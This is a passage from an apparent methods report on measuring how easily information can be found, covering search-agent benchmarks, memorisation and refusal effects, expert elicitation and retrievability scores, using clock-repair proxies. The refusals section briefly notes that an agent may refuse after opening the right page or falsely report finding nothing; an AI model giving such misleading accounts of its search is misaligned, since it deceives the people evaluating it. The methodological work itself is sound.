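How the teams chose their questions also affects the comparison. The LiveBrowseComp team threw out any question that one of three people solved within 30 minutes, which lowers the human score. Wang and colleagues threw out questions that all six of their trial models answered, which lowers the agents' scores. People and agents can also have similar average scores while solving different questions. Before replacing volunteers with an agent, a developer should give both the same harmless proxy items and check that the items people find hard are also hard for the agent.

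### Choosing the budget

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many developers' models, ran BrowseComp with several models, search engines and limits on search turns. The costs per success are calculated from OpenRouter's published averages.

| Model and search engine | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns | Cost per success at 1, 5 and 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Perplexity | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% | $0.39, $0.77, $1.11 |
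| GPT-5.6 Sol, Perplexity | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% | $0.43, $0.44, $0.61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Parallel | 20.0% | 35.2% | 69.1% | $0.03, $0.02, $0.09 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher than Opus 5 with one turn but lower with 25, so a developer who tests only one turn limit may draw the wrong conclusion about which agent searches better. Scores also depend on the search engine. At 25 turns, Opus 5 scored 89.0 percent with Perplexity and 82.2 percent with Exa. These results come from a vendor's own test, and its ten best configurations were tested on between 99 and 1,241 questions each, so small gaps between scores mean little. The models saw only excerpts from search results, not whole pages.

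A low cap on tool use can make a thorough agent look less capable than it is. Wang and colleagues allowed 40 uses of the search and page-reading tools per question. On the English questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5 percent at its "high" reasoning setting but only 16.5 percent at the maximum setting, where it exceeded the cap on 75.5 percent of questions. Those runs might have succeeded with a higher cap, just as the volunteers who were still searching when the hour ended might have succeeded with more time.

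### Answers the agent already had

An agent that answers correctly may have learned the answer in training and searched only to confirm it. To control for this, the developer runs every question with and without search tools and counts only the difference.

LiveBrowseComp tested models on BrowseComp with and without search, running each question four times per condition and counting it as solved if any run was right. With search, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved similar shares, 73.0 and 69.8 percent. Without search, MiniMax solved 44.5 percent and DeepSeek 20.4 percent, so search added 28.5 percentage points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

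The difference needs care when the developer applies it to a single item. If an agent answers from memory in 90 percent of runs, search can add at most ten points, even if the answer is on the first page of results. A small difference then says nothing about findability, and the developer should retest the item with a model that doesn't have the answer. When memory succeeds only sometimes, a rough correction divides the gain by the room for improvement:

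search success ≈ (W − C) / (1 − C)

Here W is the success rate with search and C is the rate without it. With W = 0.7 and C = 0.4, the estimate is 0.5. The formula assumes that searching never makes the agent miss an answer it would have given from memory, and that search succeeds as often in runs where memory fails as in runs where it doesn't.

Another experiment for *LiveBrowseComp* casts doubt on the first assumption. The team left the search tool working but removed every document that supported the right answer. Six models then solved an average of 6.2 percent of questions, compared with 26.1 percent without search. Apparently the agents abandoned correct answers that they could not confirm. In the runs without search, the models were also told to make their best guess, which may explain part of the gap. Subtracting the whole score without search may therefore remove too much.

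The subtraction doesn't remove all the help an agent gets from memory, because what the model remembers can also improve its queries. More than half of the agents' queries contained key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. An agent trained on clock-repair manuals might type the German trade name into its first query. Knowing the name wouldn't help it in the run without search, so the benefit would count as successful searching.

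The agent has probably been trained on the text that the developer may remove, so it may recall a fact instead of finding it. The ideal searcher would be a model trained on filtered data, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use a removed fact when the prompt supplied it. A developer without such a model can choose proxy items about events after the agent's training ended. Without search, every model scored below 2 percent on LiveBrowseComp's recent facts, and the best scores on Wang and colleagues' questions were 9.0 percent in English and 14.0 percent in Chinese. However, a recent fact has had less time to spread to other websites, so it may be harder to find than the older information it stands in for.

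Public test questions carry another risk: an agent could find a leaked answer key instead of the evidence. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data. A developer should keep its own questions private and check the logs to see which page each answer came from.

### Refusals

Many agents refuse questions about hazardous subjects, and OpenRouter gives a refused question a score of zero. That is reasonable for comparing products, but it would make hazardous information look hard to find when the agent has only refused to search. Suppose an agent refuses in 60 of 100 runs and finds the answer in 36 of the other 40. Findability is 36 percent if refusals count as failures and 90 percent if they are left out.

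The second figure is usually closer, but it can also mislead. An agent may refuse after it has already opened the right page, so some refusals may follow successful searches. It may also give a vague answer or report that it found nothing, which looks like an ordinary failure until someone reads the log. The developer should report refusals separately and give the success rate both ways.

Harmless proxy items avoid most refusals, so they are useful even when no volunteer needs protecting. A developer can also pass refused questions to a second model, as OpenAI did on a health benchmark when it used Claude Opus 5 for questions that Claude Fable 5.1 refused. In a search test, the score would then measure a mixture of two searchers. A developer can also test its own model with the safeguards off, as OpenAI did when it measured GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack software. Testing real hazardous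 items this way requires the same secure conditions as a search by vetted specialists.

### Why live searches don't repeat

An agent's results can change even when the question, prompt and budget are fixed, because search engines and websites change. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that 100 queries sent to Google twice, about a week apart, returned noticeably different results. Search companies re-rank pages and add new ones to their indexes, and websites time out or close.

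The models also change. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* describes an October 2026 preprint in which researchers put 80 questions to four versions of ChatGPT, up to 20 times each. OpenAI withdrew two of the versions before the researchers had finished. The researchers also tried to reproduce ChatGPT's sources with Google results and OpenAI's API, the usual route for automated tests. Together these returned only 26.2 percent of the pages that ChatGPT cited when it ran GPT-5.5 Instant. An agent built on the API may therefore find different pages from the ones ChatGPT's users see.

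Average scores are still fairly stable. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), three repeats on live websites gave standard deviations of at most 1.4 points. In *TaxoBench* (2026), scores varied more with live retrieval than with fixed input, but the best and worst systems stayed the same. However, a filter needs estimates for individual items, and *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) found that steady averages for web agents hid large swings on single tasks. An agent can solve different questions in different runs and still get the same average.

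Each item needs many runs, on several days, with a record of the date, model version, search engine and budget. Repeated runs of one agent don't show how other searchers would do, though. If a model never searches in German, it will fail every run on an item that can only be found that way, and the narrow confidence interval will describe only that model's success rate. Using agents from several developers helps, though they may miss some of the same items because they are trained on much of the same web.

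### Frozen document collections

Researchers can make a search test repeatable by saving a copy of part of the web and running the searches on that copy. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents to go with BrowseComp's questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and had it search for pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then checked the evidence, which took more than 400 hours. To add plausible distractors, the team had a model split each question into about seven simpler ones and saved the Google results for those. The collection averages about 6 supporting documents and 76 distractors per question.

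With the documents fixed, a researcher can change one part of the system at a time. GPT-5 answered 55.9 percent of the questions with a search program that matches words and 70.1 percent with one that compares meanings. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6 and 35.4 percent with the same two programs, but 93.5 percent when Chen and colleagues gave it the supporting documents. Nearly all of its failures therefore came from not finding the right pages. The experiment that removed the supporting documents also used this collection, and nobody could remove them from the live web.

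However, a frozen collection gives poor estimates of absolute findability. The team dropped 436 of the 1,266 questions because o3 gave no usable evidence, a page could not be saved, or the students could not complete the evidence. The answers to these questions are likely to be the hardest to find. For the remaining 830, the supporting pages are certain to be in the collection, among far fewer competing pages than on the web.

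Chen and colleagues tested the effect of size by expanding the collection nearly a hundredfold, to 9.8 million documents. With the meaning-based search, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a weak agent, fell from 10.4 to 7.1 percent. With word matching, it rose from 3.5 to 5.4 percent. They did not repeat the test with their strongest agents. A later version, which *CORE* (2026) uses, moves the questions to a general web collection of 553 million documents that wasn't built for them. But it keeps only the questions whose every step that collection supports, so it too leaves out items whose evidence is missing.

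A frozen collection is thus better for comparing agents or ranking items by difficulty than for measuring F on a given date. Another drawback for hazardous subjects is that a set of saved pages with the useful ones labelled would need as much protection as the reading list from the Nth Country Experiment.

### What an agent's success rate estimates

An agent's success rate estimates how easily a person can find information if they have that agent, can describe what they want and accept the answer they get. Agents can score around 90 percent on BrowseComp, while people searching without AI score about 30 percent. People writing filter criteria have to decide which rate to use as the baseline, and researchers face the same choice when they design control arms for uplift studies.

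Few people now search entirely without AI. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, across 243 countries. In the United States, Google showed an AI-written summary for 42 percent of queries in 2024 and 67 percent in 2025. The number of countries where these summaries appeared rose from 7 to 229.

Compared with traditional results, these summaries linked less often to sites outside the thousand most visited and more often to sources with low credibility, and their content varied less. If the only copy of the clock's service sheet is on a small museum's website, someone who reads just the summary may be less likely to find it than someone who scans the ordinary results. People do seem to stop at the summary. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew study in which users clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits with a summary and 15 percent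 of visits without one, although the searches themselves may have differed. They also cite two randomised experiments in which search tools built on language models halved the time people spent on a task. People were about as accurate when the model was right, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. AI search may therefore help people find the mainspring size for a common clock faster, but lead the owner of a rare clock to accept the wrong size.

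A summary based on one search is also a much weaker tool than an agent that keeps searching. When OpenRouter ran a single search for each BrowseComp question and passed the results to Claude Opus 5, the model answered 11 or 12 percent of the questions, depending on the search engine. With the same engines, 25 turns and a higher reasoning setting, it answered 82 to 89 percent. Both methods are AI search, so that term alone is too vague to describe a searcher's tools.

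## Expert judgements of how easily something is found

Expert judgement is the easiest way to estimate how findable a hazardous item is. A specialist who is cleared to see the item can judge it directly in minutes, without anyone searching for it. Timed searches take weeks to arrange and, like agent runs, usually have to use harmless proxy items. However, a careless question can make the experts' answers useless.

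### Asking a question that has an answer

Suppose that a developer asks five clockmakers this:

> Is the mainspring size for this mantel clock readily available?

One says yes, because she knows that the maker printed a service sheet. Another says yes because he could find the size himself in ten minutes. A third says no, because the only copy of the sheet he has seen was in a museum. They may agree on every fact and differ only about what "readily available" means and who is looking. Analysts who rate the risks of public maps and other geospatial data have to settle the same ambiguity. A better question would be:

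> Imagine 100 adults who have never repaired a clock, read only English and have no paid subscriptions. On 1 October 2026, each gets 60 minutes with a laptop, an ordinary search engine and translation software, but no AI system. How many would write down the width of this clock's mainspring, correct to within half a millimetre?

This version names the searcher, the tools, the date, the time budget and the standard of success, so the answers are estimates of F. The clockmakers may still disagree, but a timed search could now show whose estimate was closest. The developer can also change one condition at a time, such as by asking about four hours instead of one, or about people who read German.

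It may help to ask experts about locating, recognising, understanding and checking the information separately, because their answers show which step they disagree about. However, multiplying the four estimates compounds any overestimates. If the true probabilities are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, then F is about 0.27, but an expert who is ten percentage points too high at every step gets about 0.45.

### Collecting the estimates

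If experts talk before writing down their estimates, the most senior may speak first and the others may move towards that person's estimate. Structured elicitation procedures prevent this by collecting private estimates first. One is the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) recommends for ecology and conservation.

The experts first agree on what the question means. Each then privately gives a lowest plausible number, a highest plausible number and a best estimate. In some versions, each expert also states how confident they are that the range contains the true value. The experts then see one another's figures and discuss their reasons with a facilitator's help. Finally, each expert privately gives a second set of estimates, and the organiser combines them mathematically. The experts don't have to reach a consensus.

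Suppose the five clockmakers' first estimates are 85, 80, 75, 70 and 30 successes out of 100. The one who wrote 30 explains that the sheet gives the spring as a gauge number in an abandoned system, and that beginners won't know they need a conversion table. The others have converted such numbers for so long that they forgot about the step. Their second estimates are 60, 55, 50 and 45, while the fifth stays at 30, so the average falls from 68 to 48. The developer should keep the reasons as well as the numbers. If the museum later posts a conversion table beside the scan, the developer can then tell from the record that this estimate needs redoing.

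Experts don't always respond to new information so readily. Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues (2023), in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, asked 280 academics and policy researchers to predict the results of a field experiment in Pakistan, in which politicians sent recorded phone messages to their constituents. The average forecasts were often more than five times the real effects. When told that a pilot study had found no effect, forecasters who claimed no expertise in the area lowered their predictions as expected, but the self-declared experts did not. In a second round of judgements, the panel members who consider themselves experts may therefore be less likely to revise their estimates.

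The evidence for averaging experts' forecasts is stronger. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had 208 academic experts predict how much effort online workers would put into a task under 15 different incentives. The typical expert's forecasts were off by 8 percent of the average score, while the average of all the forecasts was off by 5 percent and was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual experts. Averaging only five experts' forecasts also improved accuracy considerably.

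Choosing experts by reputation did not improve accuracy. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and people who had published on a particular incentive predicted its effect no better than others. Students and online workers made larger errors than the academics because many of them misjudged the general level of effort, but they ranked the incentives just as well. If the same holds for findability, a developer could ask laypeople to sort items from easiest to hardest to find, but would need better-informed judges to decide whether an item's F is above or below a fixed value.

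DellaVigna and Pope also gave every forecaster the real results for three other incentives as reference points. A developer could likewise tell each expert how easily volunteers found three harmless items.

### Weighting experts by their record

Averaging gives every expert equal weight, although some make better estimates than others. Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows or will learn. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating experts as statistical hypotheses, which the calibration questions test.

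For each calibration question, the expert gives three numbers: a low value with a 5 percent chance that the truth is below it, a middle value with a 50 percent chance, and a high value with a 95 percent chance. Over many questions, the truth should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time, between the low and middle values 45 percent, between the middle and high values 45 percent, and above the high value 5 percent. Call these expected shares p and the observed shares s. The distance between them is

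I(s, p) = the sum of sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) over the four intervals

The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With N questions, the organiser estimates this probability by comparing 2N × I(s, p) with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The approximation improves as N grows.

Suppose two clockmakers each answer ten calibration questions. The true values fall in the first clockmaker's four intervals 0, 5, 4 and 1 times, which gives a score of about 0.68. They fall in the second clockmaker's intervals 3, 3, 2 and 2 times. Half of them are therefore outside a range that should contain nine in ten, and the score is only about 0.014.

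An expert could earn a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful. The method therefore multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher when the ranges are narrower. If the second clockmaker's information score is twice the first's, the weights are about 96 and 4 percent. The organiser can also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight.

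In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the method from 2006 to 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Weighting experts by performance generally produced combined judgements that were more accurate and more informative than weighting them equally. Part of this advantage comes from scoring the combinations on the same questions used to set the weights, and performance weighting does less well when researchers test it on questions they held back.

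The main obstacle to using the Classical Model for findability is getting enough calibration questions. A developer could ask each expert to predict how many of 90 volunteers found a sewing-machine part within an hour, then compare the prediction with the real count. Ten such questions would require 900 searches. Using 12 volunteers per question would reduce that to 120, but chance would then have a large effect on each count, so the scores would be less able to separate good judges from bad ones. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method "fairly demanding" even in general use.

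A shorter screening test might catch some of the same differences. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, people who were more accurate about one simple incentive were also more accurate about the others. Non-experts who were 100 points closer on the first were, on average, about 30 points closer on the rest, but academics were only 9 points closer. Skill at predicting searches for sewing-machine parts may also transfer poorly to a hazardous subject.

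### Why agreement is not accuracy

Developers often report how well their raters agreed, because agreement is much easier to measure than accuracy. A common statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between raters, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled at random among the items. Alpha is 1 when the raters agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, even if some skipped items. For estimates out of 100, it can count a gap of 50 as much worse than a gap of 5.

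The correction for chance matters when nearly every item gets the same label. Suppose two experts label ten items "easy to find" or "hard to find" and disagree on two. If they agreed on four easy items and four hard ones, alpha is 0.62. If all eight items they agreed on were easy, alpha is about −0.06. They agree on 80 percent of the items in both cases, but in the second the ratings give no evidence that the experts can tell easy items from hard ones. By one rule of thumb, ratings are reliable if alpha is at least 0.8 and too weak to use if it is below about 0.67.

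Low agreement between experts may mean that the question is vague or that they know too little to answer it. In either case, another panel could easily produce different estimates. High agreement is harder to interpret, because experts with the same training can make the same mistake. Averaging reduces errors that differ between experts, but if all five clockmakers on a panel overestimate how easily something is found because they forget that beginners need a conversion table, averaging won't reduce that shared error.

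*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), a study that used the IDEA protocol, compared 98 people experienced in evaluating social science with 88 beginners. Both groups judged how likely 100 published claims were to hold up when other researchers repeated the work. The two groups' judgements had a correlation of 0.48 with each other. But on the 29 claims with adequate repeat studies, the correlation with the real outcomes was only 0.25 for the experienced group and 0.18 for the beginners, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

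The experienced group classified 61 percent of these claims correctly and the beginners 69 percent, a difference of about two claims. Someone who predicted success for all 29 claims would have been right 66 percent of the time, since 19 of them held up.

### A forecast of what novices could do

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a test closer to the subject of hazardous information. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about a laboratory trial before they knew its results. The forecasters predicted what share of novices would complete three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks, both in the internet-only control arm and in a group that could also use AI models. Some forecasters were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many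 subjects.

| Forecasters | Number | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Observed result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Their median forecast for the internet-only group was more than four times the observed rate, while the superforecasters' median was less than two percentage points too high.

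The groups were small, though, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else on the internet-only forecast and got a p-value of 0.179, meaning that a difference at least as large would arise about 18 percent of the time if the groups were the same. The p-value for superforecasters against the two expert groups combined was 0.727. The team also drew repeated random samples from the responses, and in more than 75 percent of them superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, but the resampling result is only modest support for it.

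The team also scored everyone on 12 questions with known outcomes. The best 15 forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If profession made no difference, there would be a less than 2 percent chance that none of the 17 virologists made the top 15. However, the team had tried several cut-offs and calls its choice of the top 20 percent arbitrary.

The observed rate is uncertain too. In the internet-only group, 5 of the 76 people completed all three tasks, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 14 percent. The trial gives little reason to call the overall median forecast of 12 percent wrong, since it falls within that interval, but the virologists' forecast of 30 percent is well above it.

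Forecasters also expected AI to help much more than it did. Their two overall medians differed by 15 points, but the trial found no significant difference between its groups. A developer who relied on such forecasts would overestimate both what people can do with the internet alone, which makes a filter look less useful, and what a model adds, which partly offsets the first error by making the filter look more useful.

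After revealing the results, Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of the forecasters again. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the spread of forecasts narrowed considerably. The forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the results, so other people's opinions may have caused some of the narrowing. Nobody can yet check whether the new consensus is more accurate.

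Hong, Kleinman and colleagues made similar mistakes when they planned the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet-only group would complete the three tasks, but the tasks were much harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested.

The experts also underestimated success on one of the tasks, cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing in the laboratory. They had expected it to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people usually learn by working beside someone who has it, but 55.3 percent of the internet-only group succeeded. The experts had overestimated success on the three tasks together, but lowering every estimate by a fixed amount to correct for this would have made the cell-culture estimate worse.

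These forecasts all concerned laboratory success, which depends only partly on finding information. Participants also had to choose materials, do careful manual work and repeat failed attempts over several weeks. A virologist who predicted 30 percent may have correctly judged how well participants would search but misjudged how well they would do the manual work. The survey is therefore evidence of how well experts predict novices' performance in general, but only indirect evidence of how well they would estimate F.

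### The curse of expertise

Psychologists have found a similar problem outside biology. Hinds (1999), in *The curse of expertise*, asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long beginners would take to complete a complex task. In a second study, she varied people's expertise experimentally. In both studies, people with more expertise predicted worse, and techniques meant to stop them underestimating the time barely helped. Predicting how long a beginner will take is close to predicting whether one will finish a search within the time budget.

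Economists have a simple formula for this kind of error. Let K be the success rate among people who know what the expert knows, and F the rate among the intended searchers:

expert's estimate = w × K + (1 − w) × F

The weight w is 0 for an expert who sets their own knowledge aside completely and 1 for an expert who assumes that everybody shares it. If 95 percent of clockmakers and 30 percent of beginners would find the mainspring size, an expert with a w of 0.4 estimates 56 percent. If w were the same for every expert and item, a developer could measure it on proxy items and use it to correct the estimates.

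A more recent experiment suggests that the correction would be harder than that. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, had 131 students answer 40 trivia questions, see the correct answers and estimate what percentage of other students would know each one. The students did this three times with the same questions. A separate group of 100 students had already taken the test without studying and averaged 44 percent.

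As the participants learned the answers, their own scores rose from 43 to 88 percent. Their average estimate of other students' scores, already too high, rose from 53 to 57 percent. The correlation between their estimates and the questions' real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49, so they also became worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, which adjusting the average estimate cannot correct.

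These changes were small, and part of the decline may have come from repetition. In a second experiment, Tullis and Feder never revealed the answers to half of the questions. The average estimates for those questions did not get significantly worse, but the rankings did. Participants also ranked questions more accurately when they had seen the answers. An expert panel should therefore see the answer to each item it judges, even though its members may then overestimate how many people would find it.

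Tullis and Feder found no sign that people relied increasingly on their own experience as they learned. They conclude that learners lack good cues about what other people know. If so, telling clockmakers to "think like a beginner" is unlikely to help much, and showing them search logs from real beginners may work better. The clockmakers would see, for example, that most volunteers opened the right leaflet and left it within seconds.

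The choice of experts may also matter. Hinds suggests that people with intermediate expertise may predict beginners' performance best. For example, a second-year apprentice clockmaker knows what a mainspring is but may still remember a time when they didn't. Developers could test this by including a few apprentices on a panel and comparing their estimates for proxy items with the clockmakers'.

### Judging the answer instead of the search

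Even if experts are poor judges of how a beginner searches, they may be the best judges of whether what the beginner finds is correct and complete. A beginner who finds two conflicting forum posts about a clock spring may not be able to tell which is right, but a clockmaker can work out the width from the gauge number and see that the buyer also needs to know the thickness. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices in the laboratory trial had the same difficulty with AI models, because they may have lacked the background to recognise wrong or incomplete answers.

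Experts are therefore most useful for writing the marking key and deciding whether a page contains a usable answer. If a panel of clockmakers leaves the conversion table out of the key, people who find only the gauge number will count as successes, and the estimate of F will be too high however many volunteers take part.

Experts can also mark answers incorrectly. The GPQA specialists got about a third of the questions in their own fields wrong. The two people who mark each answer should therefore record their reasons. If they disagree about the spring, they can check the sheet and the conversion table, or measure the spring itself.

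A developer can also ask a clockmaker to search for the sheet rather than estimate how many beginners would find it. If a clockmaker who knows the trade names and the German catalogues finds nothing in a day, most beginners probably won't find it in an hour, though one of them might chance on the retired repairer's forum post. If the clockmaker finds it in two minutes, the developer learns that it is online and which search terms lead to it. To find out how many beginners would think of those terms, the developer still needs to test beginners, or an agent whose results on similar items match theirs.

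## Citation, indexing and copy counts

A panel of clockmakers or a search agent can assess a few hundred items, but a pretraining filter runs over hundreds of millions of documents. A developer who wants the filter to account for findability therefore needs signals that a computer can read from a document or look up in a database. Many such signals exist, and most are easy to obtain, but developers can only learn how well they predict whether a person could find a page by checking them against the success of real searchers.

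### What each signal captures

| Signal | What it captures | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Use by other scholars | Manuals, forum posts and new papers, which few scholars cite however easily people find them |
| Presence in a search index | Whether a query could match the page at all | Pages that rank below hundreds of sale listings |
| Inbound links | How often other websites point to the page | Narrow queries that only one obscure page matches |
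| Open access or paywall | Whether someone without a subscription can read the page | Paywalled papers with a free draft elsewhere, or with the answer in the abstract |
| Language | Who can read the page unaided | Searchers with translation software, who can read a German page but may never type a German query |
| Archived copies | Whether the text outlives the original page | Searchers who don't know the old address, which web archives usually require |
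| Near-duplicates in web crawls | How many pages carry the same text | Facts that other pages give in different words |

Citation counts measure how much scholars use a paper, which can differ from how easily someone can find the information in it. Suppose a paper called "Mainspring widths in mantel clocks" has three citations, while a famous study of metal fatigue has two thousand and lists the same widths in an appendix. Someone who searches for "mantel clock mainspring width" will probably see the little-cited paper first, because its title matches the query, and may never open the famous one. A filter that relied on citation counts would treat the first paper as too obscure and the appendix as too widely known.

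Citations help a searcher who has already found one relevant paper and can follow its references back or look up later papers that cite it. Trained researchers do this routinely, but a novice may not know it is possible. The weight a developer gives to citations and paywalls should therefore depend on the searcher profile, since a paywall hardly matters to someone with a university login.

The usual test for indexing is to search for a whole sentence from the page in quotation marks. A hit shows that someone who already has the text can find the page, but it is weak evidence that anyone else could. A miss doesn't prove that the page is unindexed, because many academic databases search only titles, abstracts and keywords.

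### Scoring documents by the searches that return them

A more direct signal comes from running many queries through a search system and recording where each document ranks. Azzopardi and Vinay introduced a score of this kind, retrievability, in 2008. *A Comparative Analysis of Retrievability and PageRank Measures* (2023), which sets it beside a well-known score based on inbound links, gives the formula, here with u for the utility function:

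r(d) = the sum, over all queries q in Q, of o_q × u(k_dq, c)

Q is the set of queries, and o_q is a weight for how likely people are to enter query q. k_dq is the rank of document d in the results for query q, and c is the rank at which the searcher stops reading. In the usual version, u is 1 if the document ranks at c or better and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 1, r(d) is the number of queries that return document d in the top c results.

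Retrievability takes no account of whether the searcher wanted the document. Sinha, Mall and Roy (2023), in *Findability*, proposed a score that counts only the queries to which a document is relevant and gives more credit for higher ranks:

f(d) = (1/|Q_d|) × the sum, over all queries q in Q_d, of ξ(p_dq, c)

Q_d is the set of queries to which document d is relevant, |Q_d| is the number of those queries, and p_dq is the document's rank for query q. The "convenience function" ξ is 1 at the top rank, decreases at lower ranks and is 0 beyond rank c. Sinha and colleagues offer two versions, 1/p and e^(−(p−1)/3). f(d) is a property of a document and a search system. Despite the paper's title, it is not the probability F, because it doesn't involve a person, a time budget or a marking key.

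A toy collection shows how the two scores behave. It contains a sale listing for the mantel clock, a forum post that gives the mainspring's width in millimetres, and the maker's service sheet, which gives the width as a gauge number. The table shows each document's rank for four invented queries. An asterisk marks a document that is relevant to the query.

| Query | Sale listing | Forum post | Service sheet |
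|---|---|---|---|
| mantel clock for sale | 1* | 2 | 3 |
| mantel clock stops after a day | 1 | 2* | 3 |
| mantel clock spring width | 2 | 1* | 3 |
| movement 4471 service data | 2 | 3 | 1* |
| **r(d), with c = 2 and equal weights** | **4** | **3** | **1** |
| **f(d), with c = 2 and ξ = 1/p** | **1** | **0.75** | **1** |

The listing appears in the top two for every query, so its retrievability is 4, although it doesn't give the width. The forum post is relevant to two queries and ranks first for one and second for the other, so its f(d) is (1 + 1/2)/2, or 0.75. The service sheet is the least retrievable document but has a perfect f(d), because it ranks first for the only query it is relevant to, the one with the movement number. The clock's owner would have to know that number to make the query.

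Both scores depend on choices that the formulas leave open. If people enter the four queries 50, 30, 19 and 1 times in every hundred searches, retrievability becomes 100 for the listing, 99 for the post and 1 for the sheet. Someone could also argue that the sheet is relevant to "mantel clock spring width", since it contains the answer. Its f(d) would then fall from 1 to 0.5.

Researchers summarise how unevenly a search system treats a collection with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. With N documents in ascending order of score, and sᵢ for the score of the i-th,

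G = the sum of (2i − N − 1) × sᵢ, divided by N times the sum of all the scores

G is 0 when all documents have the same score and approaches 1 when one document has all of the total score. In the toy collection, G is 0.25 for r(d) and about 0.06 for f(d).

### What the 2023 experiments found

Sinha and colleagues computed f(d) for three standard test collections. A program generated up to 50 queries for each document from its own words, averaging four words per query. Three search programs then ranked the documents, with c set at 100 and ξ at 1/p. The ranges below span the results from the three search programs.

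| Collection | Documents | Average f(d) | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 528,155 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.14–0.16 |
| Web pages | 1,692,096 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.25–0.28 |
| Short web excerpts | 8,841,823 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.30–0.38 |

Documents in the larger collections were harder to find, and findability was less evenly distributed among them. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to greater competition for the top ranks. That is plausible, but the collections are also of different kinds, and average findability hardly changed between the second and third collections, although the third has five times as many documents.

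The team also compared f(d) with retrievability, document by document, and found a correlation between −0.13 and 0.04. Using the same queries for both scores did not make them agree. A developer therefore cannot substitute one score for the other.

No human searchers took part, and the program's method of writing queries probably makes the scores too high for a novice. Queries made from a document's own words resemble those of someone who has seen the document before and wants to find it again. The clock's owner, who has never seen the word *mainspring*, would not think to search for it. The scores are also hard to interpret as success rates. An f(d) of 0.5 could describe a document that always ranks second, which nearly everyone would find, or one that ranks first for half of its queries and never appears for the rest.

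The convenience function is also a guess about how people behave. Sinha and colleagues based it on click data from four million Google results, in which only 0.63 percent of users clicked on anything below the tenth result. Someone with four hours and a strong reason to succeed will read further down. Raising c, or making ξ fall more slowly, would crudely represent a searcher with more time.

Retrievability has a similar weakness. *Retrievability in an Integrated Retrieval System* (2023) points out that even a moderate-sized collection allows too many possible queries to enumerate. Researchers therefore run a sample, and the choice of sample matters. *Exploring the Nexus Between Retrievability and Query Generation Strategies* (2024) studies that choice. For a filter, a better sample would be first queries from people who fit the searcher profile, like the queries Bailey and colleagues collected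 with their backstories. A few dozen people per proxy item would provide realistic queries, and a computer could then score every page in the results.

### One fact on many pages

The clock's owner wants the width and doesn't care which page it comes from. Three of the four toy queries could come from someone with that aim. For those three, the service sheet alone would score (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.33, and the forum post alone (1/2 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.5. If either page will do, the best ranks are 2, 1 and 1, and the score is 0.83, so the answer is easier to find than either document that contains it.

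A fact can be much easier to find when many pages give it. If each of 30 pages has a 5 percent chance of turning up in a search, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one turns up is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. A filter that scored each page separately would classify all 30 as obscure.

Real pages are seldom independent, though. Thirty exact copies of the service sheet all use the factory's number and the abandoned gauge, so a query that misses one will miss them all. Even when a query matches, a search engine may show only one copy. Three pages that explain the width in different words could help a novice more than thirty copies.

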